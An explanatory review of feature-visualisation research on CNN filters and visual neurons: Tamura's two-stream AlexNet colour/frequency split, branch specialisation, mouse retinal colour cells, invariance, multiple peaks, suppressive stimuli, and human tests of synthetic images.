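Tamura measured colour and spatial frequency in the MESs of deep filters to test whether a network separates colour from shape on its own. In the early visual areas of the primate brain, different patches of cortex process colour and orientation, and it's unclear how this division arises. If two identical streams in a network start from random weights and come to divide the work in a similar way, training alone can be enough to produce the division.

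### Two streams in AlexNet

Tamura split AlexNet into two streams that stay separate through all five convolutional layers. The last layers combine their outputs to classify the image. Tamura trained 16 copies on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with different random starting weights and some variation in the training settings. The networks' top five guesses included the correct category for 48 to 53% of new images, which is worse than the original AlexNet.

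The first-layer results come from the weights. In one network, colour index had a rank correlation of −0.57 with orientation index and −0.66 with preferred spatial frequency. The other 15 networks showed the same relationships. Colour-selective filters were mostly coarse and unoriented, while colourless ones were mostly finer and striped. A few filters, such as one with horizontal yellow and blue stripes, were selective for both colour and orientation.

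In most networks the two kinds of filter were concentrated in different streams. In one example, one stream had a median colour index of 0.46 and a median orientation index of 0.33, while the other had medians of 0.005 and 0.77. Eight of the 16 networks had significant differences between streams in all three of colour, orientation and frequency, always in this combination. Either stream could become the colourful one. Networks trained on smaller batches of images tended to separate the two kinds more, but the degree of separation was unrelated to accuracy.

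For layers 2 to 5, Tamura generated 224 × 224 MESs that maximised each filter's mean response. In the same example network, the median colour index across these layers ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 in the colourful stream and from 0.14 to 0.19 in the other. The median preferred frequency was 2 to 4 cycles per image in the colourful stream and 14 to 15 in the other. The table shows how many of the 16 networks had a significant difference between their streams.

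| Layer | Measured from | Colour index | Preferred frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | MESs | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | MESs | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | MESs | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | MESs | 16 | 16 |

When Tamura pooled the filters from all 16 networks, colour index and preferred frequency were negatively correlated (−0.44 to −0.35, depending on the layer). Colourful MESs tended to have low spatial frequencies, while colourless ones had a wide range of frequencies.

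Networks with a larger colour difference between streams in the first layer also tended to have a larger one in deeper layers, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.80. For frequency, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.41. Tamura concludes that deeper layers inherit their colour difference from the first layer, but that the tendency to inherit a frequency difference is weak. One network had no significant colour difference in its first layer, yet its deeper MESs were clearly more colourful in one stream than in the other.

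In the first of two further experiments, which used photographs instead of MESs, Tamura measured how differently each stream responded to the two photographs in every pair from a set of 1,000, and then compared the two streams' patterns of differences. The median correlation between streams fell from 0.82 in the first layer to 0.33 in the fifth. The streams therefore represent photographs more differently in the fifth layer than in the first, and the MESs' faults don't affect this result because the experiment didn't use them.

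In the second experiment, Tamura silenced one stream at a time. The loss of accuracy was more concentrated in categories of living things when the silenced stream had more colour-selective first-layer filters. An earlier version of the study, *Spontaneous segregation of visual information between parallel streams* (Tamura, 2023), linked the colour stream to inanimate objects instead, so this result needs replication.

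### Which results depend on the objective or the index?

The colour difference between streams is the most reliable of the MES results. Noise pulls the colour index towards 0.5, so it couldn't have raised the colourful stream's medians to 0.68 or above, and it would make the gap between the streams look smaller than it is.

The preferred frequencies are less reliable. A pattern with 2 to 4 cycles per image repeats every 56 to 112 pixels, but a second-layer unit in AlexNet has a receptive field only 51 pixels wide, too small to cover a full cycle. The measured frequency must therefore partly reflect how colour varies across the whole image, since the filter-mean objective fills the whole image. That objective also favours coarse colour, because turning large areas red raises the average response of any filter that responds to a uniform red patch. In the colourless stream, the values of 14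 to 15 cycles per image may partly reflect AlexNet's pooling.

The frequencies could change considerably if someone repeated the measurement with single units. The colourful filters would probably still prefer coarser patterns, since the first-layer weights, which can be inspected without an optimiser, show the same relationship.

Pooling filters from two streams that differ in both colour and frequency would produce a negative correlation between these properties even if they were unrelated within each stream. This is a simpler explanation for the pooled correlation than a link within individual filters.

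The rise from 12 to 16 networks with a colour difference does not show that the separation grows with depth, because the first-layer index describes weights and the later ones describe optimised images. The deeper layers also contain more filters, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. With 64 filters per stream, as in the first layer, complete separation would give a p-value of about 10⁻²², whereas the smallest p-value for the deeper MESs is 6 × 10⁻¹²⁷.

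The finding that colour is inherited and frequency only weakly so rests on 16 data points per layer. The approximate 95% interval is 0.15 to 0.85 for colour's correlation of 0.61, and −0.1 to 0.75 for frequency's correlation of 0.41. These intervals overlap so much that the two properties may be inherited equally strongly. Frequency is also measured less reliably than colour, and measurement error usually weakens a correlation.

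Tamura calls the colourless stream the shape stream but did not quantify orientation in the MESs, so the evidence for the stream's orientation selectivity comes entirely from the first layer. Gratings could measure orientation selectivity in later layers and also check the spatial frequencies. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes a grating test for every layer of a network, with 25 frequencies, 15 orientations and four phases.

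The results for other architectures also come only from first-layer weights, with one trained network of each kind. In VGG11, the median colour indices of the two streams were 0.00082 and 0.022. The difference was statistically significant, but both medians are close to zero. ResNet26 and an AlexNet with three streams showed much larger differences:

| Network | Stream | Median colour index | Median orientation index | Mean preferred frequency (cycles per filter) |
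|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet26 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| ResNet26 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Three-stream AlexNet | 1 | 0.018 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Three-stream AlexNet | 2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Three-stream AlexNet | 3 | 0.0021 | 0.85 | 2.31 |

With three streams, the striped filters divided again into a coarser and a finer group.

### Evidence for the same split in other networks

Krizhevsky and colleagues had noticed the first-layer split in the original AlexNet, whose two halves ran on separate processors. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) used MESs to show that the split extends to the second layer. The split reappeared when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of objects. In a network with four branches, the filters divided by frequency as well as colour,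 much as in Tamura's three streams.

Voss and colleagues also found signs of the split in networks without branches in their early layers. They calculated the main factors of variation in the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. The strongest factor separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to be frequency. This analysis doesn't need MES, so it supports Tamura's result without sharing the optimiser's weaknesses. It also suggests that separate streams reveal a division that would exist without them.

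In the later layers of AlexNet, Voss and colleagues found only a subtle split, with dozens of small clusters of filters instead of one clear division. This is consistent with Tamura's result, because the two halves of the original AlexNet exchange information after the second layer, whereas Tamura's streams stay separate until after the fifth layer.

InceptionV1 has a clearer split in some of its later layers, which contain parallel branches with filters of different widths. In the fourth convolutional layer, all nine of the filters that distinguish colour from black and white are in the branch with the widest filters (5 × 5), which has only 32 of the layer's 256 filters. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found that a branch with 1 × 1 filters contributed heavily to the colour features in a later layer, so filter width alone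 doesn't determine which branch processes colour.

### An inventory of InceptionV1

MESs have also helped researchers sort filters by eye. In 2020 Chris Olah and other members of the Circuits project, which tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, grouped the 1,056 filters of its first five layers into families. They looked at each filter's MES, photographs that excited it and its connections to neighbouring layers.

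The first layer consists mostly of striped Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters. Some second-layer filters respond to an edge regardless of which side is lighter. Third-layer filters respond to lines, small curves and textures, and filters in later layers respond to more complex shapes and the boundaries of objects. The grouping of filters into families is provisional, and the researchers spent only a few minutes on some filters. This inventory doesn't include numerical measurements like Tamura's, so it can't be used to confirm the stream medians.

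A single preferred frequency can misdescribe a filter. For example, fifteen filters in the fourth layer respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines them with several MESs per filter, photographs, and artificial images that vary the border's angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each filter preferred a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. Their weights supported the interpretation that they detect borders between high and low frequencies, since each filter combined earlier filters that respond to high frequencies with others that respond to low ones. Similar filters exist in AlexNet and two other networks.

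The high-frequency side of these MESs contained only greens and magentas, perhaps because the earlier high-frequency filters also respond slightly to those colours. In a green and magenta pattern, the green channel falls where red and blue rise, which pushes the colour index towards 1. These filters would therefore count as strongly colour selective, even though their main role is to detect a change in spatial frequency.

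*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in the mouse brain. The researchers used a network fitted to neurons' responses to generate 20 different images predicted to excite each neuron strongly. For many neurons, one part of the receptive field responded best to a fixed, coarser pattern, while the other responded well to different sections of a finer texture. When the researchers showed mice such images, the target neurons responded at 75% of the level produced by their best single image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

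The Circuits researchers couldn't classify filter 44 in InceptionV1's second layer. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later analysed the layer with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. Gorton found that filter 44 contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. The analysis also revealed curve features at orientations that no single filter had seemed to cover, so a list of a layer's filters doesn't fully describe what the layer detects.

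Sparse autoencoders may in turn divide features too finely. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that individual filters and autoencoder features both break up a single continuous representation of a curve's orientation. Its alternative method gives each feature several dimensions, so a single feature stays active for curves at every angle and represents the angle as a position on a circle. On this account, the preferred orientation of each curve filter is a sample from a continuous range, and the gaps between the filters' preferred orientations have no special meaning.

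### A colour-sensitive cell in the mouse retina

Höfling and colleagues used MESs to predict a previously unknown form of colour tuning in living retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, and then tested the prediction. They showed isolated mouse retinas a film of outdoor scenes in green and ultraviolet and recorded the cells' activity with a fluorescent calcium indicator.

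They then trained a small convolutional network to predict each cell's response. On film clips that the network had not seen, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.48 with the measured responses, compared with 0.38 for a version that was linear up to its output. Because the cells respond to change over time, each MES was a short film clip instead of a still image. Some clips flickered rapidly. The researchers traced this to the objective, which rewarded the average response over 0.66 seconds. A cell that responds only briefly needs repeated stimulation to keep that average high. The flicker disappeared when they averaged over a shorter period.

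Most MESs became brighter or darker in both colours together, but for 24 of the 36 cells in group G28, the MES became brighter in ultraviolet and darker in green at the same place. The linear version of the model predicted this opposition for only nine of the 36, so a conventional linear analysis could easily have missed it.

To test the prediction, the researchers chose 11 MESs from different cell groups and showed them to new retinas. They presented each one at 25 positions because they could not centre it on every cell at once. Five of the 11 groups responded most strongly to their own MES, and three more gave it their second-strongest response. G28 was especially selective, with a response to its own MES 2.58 standard deviations above its average response to the other ten. Two related groups also responded strongly to the G28 stimulus, but the same difference was only about 1.0 for them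 because they responded well to several others.

The researchers also recorded electrical signals from four transient suppressed-by-contrast cells, a type they suspected was the same as G28. These cells also preferred the G28 stimulus, and most of the other MESs suppressed them. Four control cells of a different type showed no such preference. The sample was small, but because the recordings were electrical and the stimulus was placed precisely on each cell, they rule out the calcium signal and the position grid as explanations.

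An MES alone couldn't show how the two colours interact, so the researchers varied the green and ultraviolet contrast of the G28 stimulus separately and mapped the model's response to each combination. The cells responded mainly to ultraviolet at low contrast, but green light also suppressed them at higher contrast. An MES made with a lower contrast limit might not have revealed this opposition. Electrical recordings from two example cells showed a similar pattern.

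Höfling and colleagues suggest that these cells help the mouse notice when its view moves from the ground to the sky, where there is less green light and more ultraviolet. They tested this using the cuts between film clips. On average, a G28 cell responded more strongly to a ground-to-sky cut than to another kind of cut 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was the best result of any cell group, though a single cell would still often respond more strongly to the other cut. They haven't yet tested whether mice use the signal to guide their behaviour.

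## What does a single best stimulus leave out?

The MES of the G28 cells couldn't show how their two colours interact. Every MES has this limitation, because it is a single point on a response surface with one dimension for each pixel value. It doesn't show how fast the response falls around that point, which changes to the image leave the response unchanged, whether the surface has other peaks, or which patterns reduce the response.

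### One peak, two tuning curves

Suppose two filters have the same weights, which match vertical stripes, but one has a bias of +5 and the other −5. A ReLU follows each filter. The table gives their responses to a striped patch of fixed contrast.

| Stripes | Weighted sum | Response with bias +5 | Response with bias −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 9 | 14 | 4 |
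| Rotated by 20 degrees | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Vertical, shifted by half a cycle | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The bias changes every weighted sum by the same amount, so the two filters have the same MES and the same readouts. But when the stripes are 20 degrees from the preferred orientation, the first filter responds at 73% of its peak and the second at 20%. The first filter also responds to a plain grey patch at a third of its peak, while the second does not respond to it.

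Researchers can read a first-layer filter's bias from the network's parameters, but the tuning width of a deep filter depends on the biases and ReLUs of every earlier layer, so they have to measure it.

A unit's tuning width also differs for different kinds of image change. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, compared these widths in a version of ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They found an image that strongly excited a unit, then searched for images that drove the unit at a chosen lower level and were as similar to or as different from the first image as possible. In the middle layers, the most different images were much farther from the first image than the most similar ones were, so the response fell steeply for some changes and slowly for others. In the second-to-last layer, they were on average only 1.77 times as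 far. A narrow orientation curve in a middle layer is therefore a poor guide to how narrowly the same unit is tuned to colour.

Stopping the optimiser early can also change the apparent shape of the tuning curve. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce later found that tuning curves of neurons in monkeys were bell-shaped when the search for a best image had come close to the peak. When it had not, the curves looked like ramps, from which no tuning width can be measured.

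### Changes that make no difference

Invariance is the extreme case of broad tuning, in which a property can change a lot while the response stays nearly constant. Wang and Ponce (2022) recorded a monkey neuron that responded most strongly to a reddish-pink, round object. They traced a ring of images around this peak, all of which drove the neuron at 80% of its maximum. Along the ring, the object kept roughly the same shape while its colour went around the hue circle, so the best image alone would have made the neuron seem more selective for pink than it was.

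Finding that ring took a dense grid of images around the peak. Cadena and colleagues search for invariances more directly, by optimising a batch of images together to maximise

J = Σ h(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term rewards strong responses. In the second, P is the probability of an image under a model of natural images. The third rewards the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured from the activations they produce in the preceding layer. The average distance would be less effective because it can be high even when half the images are copies of one pattern and the other half are copies of its negative.

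They first tried the method on their imperfect complex cell, which slightly prefers one phase. Without the third term, four of six images ended up at the best phase. With λ set to 2, the six phases were evenly spaced. If λ is too large, the batch includes images that barely excite the unit. For real units, they therefore chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum, a threshold they picked by looking at the images.

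In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, the method at least doubled the distance between the two most similar images compared with ordinary runs, and increased it up to 100-fold for some units. The images varied much less for units in a copy of the network with random weights, so training must produce most of the invariance.

One unit in this layer responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depended on the spacing and colour of the lines, but not on the grid's position or angle or the background colour. A single MES for this unit would give a reliable spatial frequency, but its orientation and background hue could differ in another run. Another unit responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The shape's position mattered, but its size and colours could vary considerably.

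To measure the first kind of invariance, Cadena and colleagues optimised a picture twice as large as the receptive field so that every crop of it would excite the unit. They then divided the average response to the crops by the average response to the batch of separate images. The two averages were similar for texture units like the grid detector, but for shape units the average for the crops was much lower. One shape unit preferred a circular pattern with rays pointing outward, but its large picture looked like a field of slanted edges. Maximising a filter's average over its whole response map, as Tamura did, has much the same effect, so the MES of a shape filter may show edges without the shape they belong to.

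In the early layers of ResNet-50, the batches were less varied on average, and almost none of the units tolerated shifts of the whole pattern. The two networks classify photographs about equally well, and a single MES per unit would not have revealed this difference.

Ding and colleagues, who discovered the two-part receptive fields in mice, later applied the same idea to models of visual neurons. They scored how varied each neuron's images were, on a scale where an ideal simple cell, which responds to only one phase, gets 0 and an ideal complex cell gets 1. The scores of 10,228 neurons were spread continuously along this scale, with no clear division between invariant and non-invariant neurons. The researchers also altered each neuron's best image in random directions, matching the total pixel difference in the varied set. The neurons responded much less to these images, which shows that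 the invariance applies only to particular changes.

Searching photographs is an inefficient way to find such invariances. When Ding and colleagues searched 41 million patches of photographs, only 0.006% reached 85% of the best image's response in their model, and those patches were less varied than the synthetic images.

A batch of six or 20 images still leaves gaps, because an image halfway between two good ones may not excite the unit. In *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues instead trained a network to generate a continuous family of images that all excite one neuron. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) extended this method to compare neurons. They learned a ring of images for each of 100 neurons in the monkey primary visual cortex, then moved, rotated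 and stretched each ring to excite every other neuron as strongly as possible.

This comparison separates units that share an MES. A simple cell's one pattern also excites a complex cell with the same orientation and frequency, but most of the complex cell's ring does not excite the simple cell. The 100 neurons formed five groups. The two largest were simple and complex cells, and one of the smaller groups preferred checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to them. A second model with a different architecture responded to the rings 89% as strongly as it did to rings learned from that model itself, so the results don't depend heavily on the details of one model. But the method assumes that a single number can describe each neuron's invariance, which would be too simple for a unit that tolerates changes in both colour and position.

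### Separate peaks

A unit may also respond to several patterns with no gradual path between them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, introduced a systematic way to look for these patterns. They took the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that most excited a hidden unit in a variant of AlexNet and grouped them by the activations they produced. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and started one run of the optimiser from each average.

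For the output unit that identifies bell peppers, the runs produced images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. A preferred hue measured from any one of these images would be misleading. Images for units in the first two layers did not vary noticeably. From the third layer on, the images differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and the differences grew with depth.

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, so ten images do not show that there are ten peaks. In some later layers, runs that started from very different pictures, such as a white photocopier and a truck, ended with the same kind of image. The 2016 method can also miss variety because it lacks a term like Cadena and colleagues' distance term, which keeps runs from drifting towards one slightly preferred pattern. This may partly explain why it found so little variety in early layers.

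Tuning curves can show several peaks without an optimiser. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* reports curves for AlexNet and VGG-16 units as an object turned through a full circle. Besides the two-peaked units in AlexNet's third-last layer, most units in both networks had broad curves with several peaks when the object was a wire shape or a scooter. Most units in AlexNet's second-last layer also had several peaks when pictures of a shoe, a car, a banana and a staple were rotated in the image plane. Neurons in the corresponding area of the monkey brain usually have a single peak.

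These results come from the last three layers of each network, which are fully connected, and the stimuli were whole objects instead of gratings. They show that a trained unit can have several preferred orientations, but not how often this happens in convolutional filters.

In their 2022 study, Wang and Ponce looked for separate peaks by comparing two kinds of search. One started at a known peak and moved as far from it as possible while keeping the response at a set level. The other did the same from random starting images. The random starts always ended farther from the peak, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in two of the middle layers and more in later ones. They conclude that ridges connect the peaks of middle-layer units, while the peaks of late units are more isolated. This conclusion assumes that the first search could reach every connected image. If it sometimes got stuck, some of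 the apparently separate peaks may be connected.

Two best images that look different may also contain the same local pattern. In their later experiments, Wang and Ponce used the same monkey neuron's responses to guide two image generators, one that produces textures and one that produces objects. At one recording site, the first produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird on grass, and both images evoked about the same firing rate. The curved edge of the surface also appeared in the bird's neck. Across sites, pairs of images from the same neuron were only slightly more similar than pairs from different neurons, with average similarity scores of 0.414 and 0.397. Shared local patterns therefore don't rule out that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

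### Patterns that suppress the response

An ordinary MES can also hide a pattern that strongly reduces the response. Suppose a unit combines two earlier filters, p for vertical red stripes and q for diagonal blue ones, with no overlap between their weights:

r = max(p · x, 0) − max(q · x, 0)

With the length of the image fixed, the best image is a copy of p and contains none of q. If the earlier layer had no ReLUs, the unit would be linear and its best image would be p − q, which includes the negative of the blue stripes. With the ReLUs, adding the negative of q doesn't raise the response, so the best image leaves it out. But q still lowers the response to a photograph that contains both patterns. If p contributes 10 and q subtracts 6, the response is 4 instead of 10.

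In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied how common such suppression is in V4, a mid-level visual area of the monkey brain, and in image classifiers. They first calculated the skewness of each unit's responses to photographs, which is the average cubed difference from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A unit whose responses are symmetric about the mean has a skewness of 0. A unit that responds with 0 to nine images and 10 to a tenth has a skewness of 2.67.

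| Units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet50, late layer | 4.43 |
| V4 neurons | 0.87 |

The network values are for responses after the ReLU. The median was 2.02 in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet. Depth is not the only influence, because the median in one layer of NASNetMobile was only 0.44. Gondur and colleagues suspect that the ReLUs in this network rarely output zero because its many additions of earlier outputs raise their input. The filter with a bias of +5 in the earlier example works the same way, since it responds to grey and its response can fall below that level.

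A low skewness doesn't prove that any particular pattern suppresses a unit. To test whether particular patterns suppress neurons in V4, the researchers fitted a small network to each neuron and used it to predict which ten of 500,000 photographs would produce the strongest responses and which ten the weakest. They then showed these photographs to the monkeys. The typical response to the strongest images was higher than 98.5% of responses to random photographs, and the typical response to the weakest was higher than only 5.5%. The weakest images also reduced firing below its level for a blank grey screen, although many contained vivid patterns.

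Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, searched photographs for the stimulus that excites a neuron least and also generated one, which they call a least exciting input. They used the same procedure as for an MES, except that each step lowers the response. They gave all images the same L2 norm within the receptive field, so that an image couldn't produce a weak response just by being faint.

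The photographs that activated a simulated simple cell least had its preferred orientation but a different phase. Those that activated a simulated complex cell least had nothing in common. Many real neurons in the primary visual cortex fitted neither case, because their weakest images differed from their strongest in orientation, spatial frequency or texture as well. In V4, the weakest images had their own curves, textures and colours. The same pattern appeared in three visual areas of the mouse.

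Karantzas and colleagues used models fitted to V4 neurons, which let them test far more photographs than an animal could view. They predicted each modelled neuron's response to a photograph from the photograph's similarity to the images that excited the neuron most and least. For neurons with a skewness below 2, replacing either image with a random one made the predictions clearly worse. For neurons with a skewness above 2, only the most exciting image mattered. Even with both images, the predictions explained on average only 23% of the variation for the first group and 13% for the second, so two images are far from a full description of a neuron.

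### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Gondur and colleagues tested how much each extreme reveals about the rest of a unit's tuning. They trained a small network to reproduce a unit's responses to a chosen set of images, then tested it on random photographs outside that set.

For the models of V4 neurons, training on only the images that evoked the strongest responses was worse than training on random photographs. Training on images that evoked the strongest and weakest responses was better than random as long as there were fewer than about 5,000 training images. Training on thousands of images synthesised to maximise and minimise the response worked poorly. The researchers think these images were too similar to each other and too unlike photographs. An MES and its opposite would therefore be a weak basis for predicting a V4 neuron's responses. The paper doesn't report how synthesised images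 performed for network units.

For 219 ResNet50 units, with responses taken after the ReLU, models predicted a unit's responses better when trained on the 2,000 photographs that excited it most than when trained on random ones. This fits the idea that such units mainly signal the presence of what they prefer. Training on both the most and least exciting photographs still improved the predictions substantially, and it also helped for responses taken before the ReLU. The paper suggests a reason. If a unit detects dogs, for example, a model trained only on dogs may learn small differences between breeds without learning that the unit ignores cats and aeroplanes.

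Volunteers saw pairs of photographs and guessed which would produce the larger response. For V4 models, they did best after seeing examples from both extremes. For ResNet50 units, they did as well with the strongest examples alone as with both, and worse with only the weakest. A unit's weakest photographs can thus improve a fitted model even if people recognise no pattern in them.

### A least exciting stimulus for a filter

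In networks like ResNet50, the peak probably accounts for more of a filter's response in deep layers than in early ones. Early units' responses vary both above and below their average, so their weakest images contain information that an MES lacks. Late units respond strongly to only a few photographs, and the ReLU discards much of the variation at the low end. But late units also tend to have more isolated peaks, so one MES may show only one of the patterns they prefer. Since NASNetMobile doesn't follow the trend, it is worth calculating a layer's skewness from a sample of photographs before deciding how much to rely on the peak.

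Minimising the response as well requires only a change of sign in the objective and about as much computing time as finding the MES. The objective should use the response before the ReLU, because the gradient after the ReLU vanishes once the response reaches zero. The image also needs a fixed norm, since with only an upper limit the optimiser could return a plain grey image.

For a linear unit, the stimulus that minimises the response is the photographic negative of the maximally exciting stimulus (MES), so it adds no new information. For an ideal complex cell, many unrelated images give a response of zero, so each restart of the search can return a different one. If several restarts agree on a pattern that is not the negative of the MES, the filter probably has a separate suppressing pattern. Adding that pattern to the MES at increasing contrast then shows how much it reduces the response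 that the next layer receives.

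## Does the synthetic image describe how a unit responds to ordinary images?

A network trained on photographs normally receives only photographs, but an optimiser can put any pattern of pixels into an MES. The MES can therefore drive a unit far beyond any response it gives in normal use. If ordinary images never produce responses near that peak, the unit may be tuned differently there, and the colour or frequency of the MES would describe behaviour that never occurs in practice.

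### A peak outside the working range

For example, take a unit with the response

v + 5 × max(t − 8, 0)

where v is the contrast of vertical stripes in the image and t is the contrast of a fine checkerboard. If t never exceeds 3 in photographs, the second term is always zero for them, and the unit is just a stripe detector. An optimiser with a total contrast of 20 to spend (v² + t² = 400) can do much better than pure stripes, which give a response of 20. The best image has a checkerboard contrast of 19.6 and a stripe contrast of only 3.9, and its response is 62. Anyone measuring spatial frequency from it would get the frequency of the checkerboard, which never affects the unit's response to a photograph.

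Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that synthetic images optimised for InceptionV1's filters almost always produced about ten times the response of the photographs that excited the same filters most.

Part of this gap may come from averaging the responses over each filter's whole map. A photograph might contain the filter's preferred pattern in a tenth of its area, while a synthetic image repeats it everywhere. The average would then be ten times higher even if no single unit responded more strongly than it does to photographs.

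Borowski and colleagues also tried stopping the optimiser as soon as the response matched that of the photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural than the usual ones, had much less colour contrast, and showed hardly any meaningful features. An image can therefore produce the same response as a photograph without looking like one.

The size of the gap also depends on how the network was trained. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Some of its units responded slightly more strongly to a photograph than to their synthetic image, so the optimiser can't have found the image that excites those units most.

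### Can people predict responses from the image?

If an MES describes how a filter responds to ordinary images, people who study it should be able to predict which photographs excite the filter. Borowski and colleagues tested this with filters from nine layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine synthetic images that excited a filter strongly and nine that excited it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the filter's responses, and picked the one they thought excited it more. In other trials, the examples were photographs instead of synthetic images. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of examples.

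Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly excited a filter and made two versions, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed to reduce the response as much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the version that excited the filter more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tasks.

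| Experiment | Examples shown | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | One strongest | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
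| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Nine strongest | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic images clearly helped in the first task, but photographs helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

The example photographs came from the same extremes as the test photographs, which might seem unfair. If a filter responds to boats, for instance, participants could match the water around them without knowing what the filter detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to predict responses to natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs for prediction, but it doesn't establish which kind of image better isolates the cause of a response.

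The covered-patch task tests this, and synthetic images had no significant advantage in it. Simple rules that ignored the filter, such as choosing the version that left the main object visible, were right about 63% of the time. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Accuracy varied much more between filters than between kinds of example. One of the easier filters seemed to respond to yellow and black together, which was easy to see in both the examples and the test photographs.

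*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, the utility of synthetic images was roughly 30 percentage points in the first task but only about 7 in the second.

Most of these results come from InceptionV1, the network for which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where they compared the two. Synthetic images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still better.

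They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of each unit's responses, with a similar change at the low end. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. It also fell sharply with example photographs, so some of the difficulty comes from showing only extremes. The synthetic images helped people recognise the few photographs at the very top of a unit's range but hardly helped with those just below.

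Later work has looked for tests that need less human effort and for clearer images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automated scores, such as how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and compares them with human judgements. Görgün and colleagues report that their VITAL images, which imitate the statistics of photographs, did better than older kinds in a user study, but some of the features that people recognised may have come from the photographs.

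Geirhos and colleagues also asked why some units are easier to predict than others. For 84 InceptionV1 units, they started the optimiser from strongly exciting photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction over the first steps. A linear unit's gradient never changes direction. People tended to predict units more accurately when the gradient changed direction less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between change and accuracy. This suggests that synthetic images are more informative for units that behave almost linearly around photographs. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and accuracy was unrelated to a second measure, based on how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line.

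### A different route through the network

A synthetic image and a photograph can excite the same unit through different filters in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in InceptionV1, using units in the last layer because each has a known role, such as responding to cats.

Researchers generated ten synthetic images for each of ten classes and recorded the activations in every layer. They calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled this correlation so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

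In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity score stayed near 0. A photograph of a cat produced activations there that were no more similar to those for a synthetic cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

To check whether any unfamiliar image would give this result, they also repeated the comparison with photographs from a collection that shares no categories with the network's training set. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still produced more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph of its class did. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore does not explain the low scores.

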